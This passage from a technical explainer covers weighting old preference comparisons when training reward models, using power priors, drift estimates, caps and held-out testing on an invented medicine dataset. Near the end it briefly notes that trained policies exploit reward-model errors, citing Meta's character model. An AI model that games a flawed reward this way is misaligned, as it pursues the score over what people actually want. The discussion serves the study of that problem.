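Now suppose the new judges see answers from the current model instead. The developer has 10,000 old comparisons between a cautious and a direct answer to questions about medicines. The cautious answer was preferred in 60% of these, and in 54% of 400 new comparisons. The developer has already aligned the definitions, as Rebiotix did for Rebyota, and corrected for any known difference in who the judges were.

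The estimated drift is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. By the best-weight formula, the 10,000 old comparisons are then worth about 70 new ones, so each old comparison should have a weight of 0.007. They would be worth about 20 new comparisons if the drift were 11 points, and 2,000 if it were 1 point.

The table shows the typical error in the estimated share, in percentage points, for several choices of weight.

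| The old comparisons count as | Drift of 1 point | Drift of 6 points | Drift of 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 new labels | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (full weight) | 1.1 | 5.8 | 10.6 |

Counting the old data as 70 new labels is fairly safe because it helps a little if the drift is 6 points or less and does little harm if the drift is 11. Counting it as 2,000 new labels would cut the error by more than half if the drift were 1 point, but nearly quadruple the error if the drift were 11.

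The safe choice also gains very little. If the drift is 6 points, this choice reduces the typical error by about 8%, which the developer could match by collecting 70 more labels. For a single share on a single topic, collecting the labels would often be simpler than borrowing.

### Weights by topic, with a cap

Because opinion may have shifted on some topics and not on others, the developer should compare old and new labels separately for each topic.

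This creates a new problem, because some topics will show no gap by chance. Suppose that 58% of both old and new judges prefer the shorter of two recipes. With 400 new labels, the interval for the drift runs from about −5 to +5 points. If the drift were actually 5 points, the old data would be worth only about 100 new labels, but a formula that relied on the observed gap would give all 10,000 old labels full weight.

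A cap prevents this, and data from the other topics can help set the cap. Suppose the developer has the same amounts of data on 25 topics, and the typical gap between old and new shares is 4.7 points (the square root of the average squared gap). Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points, so the typical drift is √(4.7² − 2.5²), or about 4 points. At that drift, 10,000 old labels are worth about 150 new ones. The 95% interval for the typical drift is about 2.7 to 6 points, which makes the old labels worth between 330 and 70 new ones. That range is much narrower than the 20 to 2,000 from medicines alone, although it assumes that the topics drifted independently and in no common direction.

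The developer could then use each topic's observed gap to set the weight of its old data, but never count the old data on any topic as more than 150 new labels. The old data would still count as 70 new labels for medicines and would count as 150 for recipes. For recipes, borrowing at the cap reduces the error as long as the drift is below about 6 points, and the whole interval is below that limit.

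Li and colleagues use a different safeguard in their algorithm, which chooses among options using old and new data. They score each option by the median of three numbers: the average of the new data, a random draw that reflects the uncertainty in the new data, and a random draw that also uses the old data. If the old data are badly wrong, the third number is usually the highest or lowest, so it doesn't become the score. Like the cap, this method depends on an assumption about the size of the drift.

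### Power priors in transfer learning

These weights suit an estimate of one share per topic, but a reward model learns much more from each comparison, including facts and habits of style that may not have drifted. The weights are therefore only a starting point, and the developer has to test whether a higher weight works better.

Transfer learning is the machine learning term for using data from one task to help with another. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, use "negative transfer" to mean that a model predicts worse after taking the old data into account than before. They attribute it to mistaken assumptions about conditions specific to the old data, such as the quality of care at the hospital that supplied them. To counter it, they weight each old record by its estimated relevance, which resembles using a power prior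 with a different weight for every record.

Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2025) tested power priors in *A Principled Approach to Bayesian Transfer Learning*. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to 40 new observations, borrowing from 80 old ones whose intercept and slope differed from those of the new data by a set amount. They compared new data alone, full pooling and power priors, including the empirical Bayes version. The table shows the average squared error for the intercept and slope.

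| Difference between old and new | New data only | Full pooling | Empirical Bayes power prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| 0.3 | 0.227 | 0.113 | 0.133 |
| 0.6 | 0.227 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.227 | 0.551 | 0.218 |

The power prior was never much worse than the better of the two extremes, and it beat both when the old and new data differed moderately. Using the new data alone was usually best once the new values were about three standard deviations from the old estimate.

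Someone with real data does not know the true values, so they cannot calculate these errors. Bretherton and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a method from the data alone. The first scored each method's predictions on the same new observations used to fit it. This favoured ignoring the old data even when old and new had identical true values, because a model fitted only to the 40 new points follows them closely. The second left out one new observation at a time, fitted the model to everything else and scored its prediction for the missing one. They found that this leave-one-out check picked the best method at every level of difference.

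Which method is best depends on the measure, however. The second simulation imitated a melanoma trial with 40 new patients and 300 old ones. At the smallest non-zero difference, full pooling had a squared error of 0.108, compared with 1.115 for the new data alone, yet the leave-one-out check ranked full pooling lower. Full pooling's 90% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time, and its predictions for new patients were worse. A developer who wants to predict new judgements has reason to prefer the leave-one-out ranking, though it might not suit someone who wants the most accurate estimate of a treatment's effect.

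### Training at several weights and testing on new labels

For the invented dataset, the developer could train four versions of the reward model: one without the old comparisons, one with the calculated weights, one with ten times those weights, and one with full weight. For medicines, the weights would be 0, 0.007, 0.07 and 1.

The test set should contain only new labels. The 25 topics have 250,000 old labels and 10,000 new ones, so a random sample of all of them would be about 96% old and would favour whichever model best reproduced past opinion. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models on later sessions.

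The developer divides the new labels into five parts, trains on four plus the weighted old data, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. This takes five training runs per weight, which is more practical than the 10,000 needed to leave out one label at a time. All judgements of the same pair should stay in the same part, and old labels on test pairs should stay out of training. Otherwise, the model could score well by remembering the pair.

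Average loss, −log p, suits this test better than accuracy, which is too crude. A reward model that gives the cautious answer a 60% chance of winning and one that gives it 54% have the same accuracy, because both pick the cautious answer, but their losses differ.

Even then, small differences will be hard to detect. If two versions disagree on 10% of the 10,000 new comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. For medicines alone, with 400 labels, the typical error is about 1.6 points. The test is therefore precise enough for choosing an overall multiplier for the weights, but not a separate one for each topic.

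Training runs also differ by chance, so each version needs several runs from different random starting points. Three starting points, four weights and five parts make 60 runs. A developer might have to use a small reward model for that many runs, and the best weight for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

The developer should write down the weights, the cap and the measure before seeing the results, and keep a final batch of new labels to test the winner. According to Ji, the FDA similarly asks trial sponsors, in its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, to document their code, software versions and the random seeds used to start a simulation.

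### Where the analogy breaks

A trial usually estimates one or two quantities, and even the models that Bretherton and colleagues tested had only three and seven parameters. A reward model can have billions. Its old data have no single effective sample size, because the same comparison may be as useful as a new one for showing that an answer got a drug interaction wrong, but nearly worthless for showing how much caution people want now. The best-weight formula needs one drift and one variance, and nobody has shown how to calculate the equivalent for a large network.

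One partial solution borrows the period effect from platform trials. The reward model could include an extra term for old labels on medicines, which would absorb the general shift away from cautious answers:

log-odds of choosing the cautious answer = r(cautious) − r(direct) + ν × (1 if the label is old, 0 if it is new)

In the example, ν (nu) would be about 0.25. The old labels could then keep full weight for everything else the model learns from them. Koren's model of Netflix ratings worked on the same principle. But the developer has to know in advance which kind of preference has shifted, and has to assume that it shifted equally for every question about medicines.

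A second difference is that a trial reports an error in its estimate unchanged, while training a policy magnifies it. If borrowing makes a trial's estimate 6 points too high, the published figure is 6 points too high. For the policy, adding the old data at full weight raises the estimated share of judges who prefer the cautious answer from about 54% to 60%, and its score lead over the direct answer from 0.16 to 0.40. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, as in Llama 3. By the formula for the best policy, the model trained on the new labels alone would give the cautious answer 83% of the time, and the model trained on the pooled data would give it 98% of the time, though only about 54% of current judges prefer it.

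The policy also exploits the reward model's errors, as Meta's character model did, whereas a patient's outcome does not change in response to a statistician's mistake. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the policy can go but does not fix a reward that is outdated or easy to exploit.

A good score on new labels is not enough to choose a weight. RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that developers train reward models to predict preferences, not to produce good policies, and that a more accurate model can lead to a worse policy. The developer should train a policy from each of the two or three best reward models and have new judges compare the policies' answers directly. Even if 1,000 judgements split 53% to 47%, chance could explain the difference, so this test can detect a badly chosen weight but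 is too imprecise to refine a good one.
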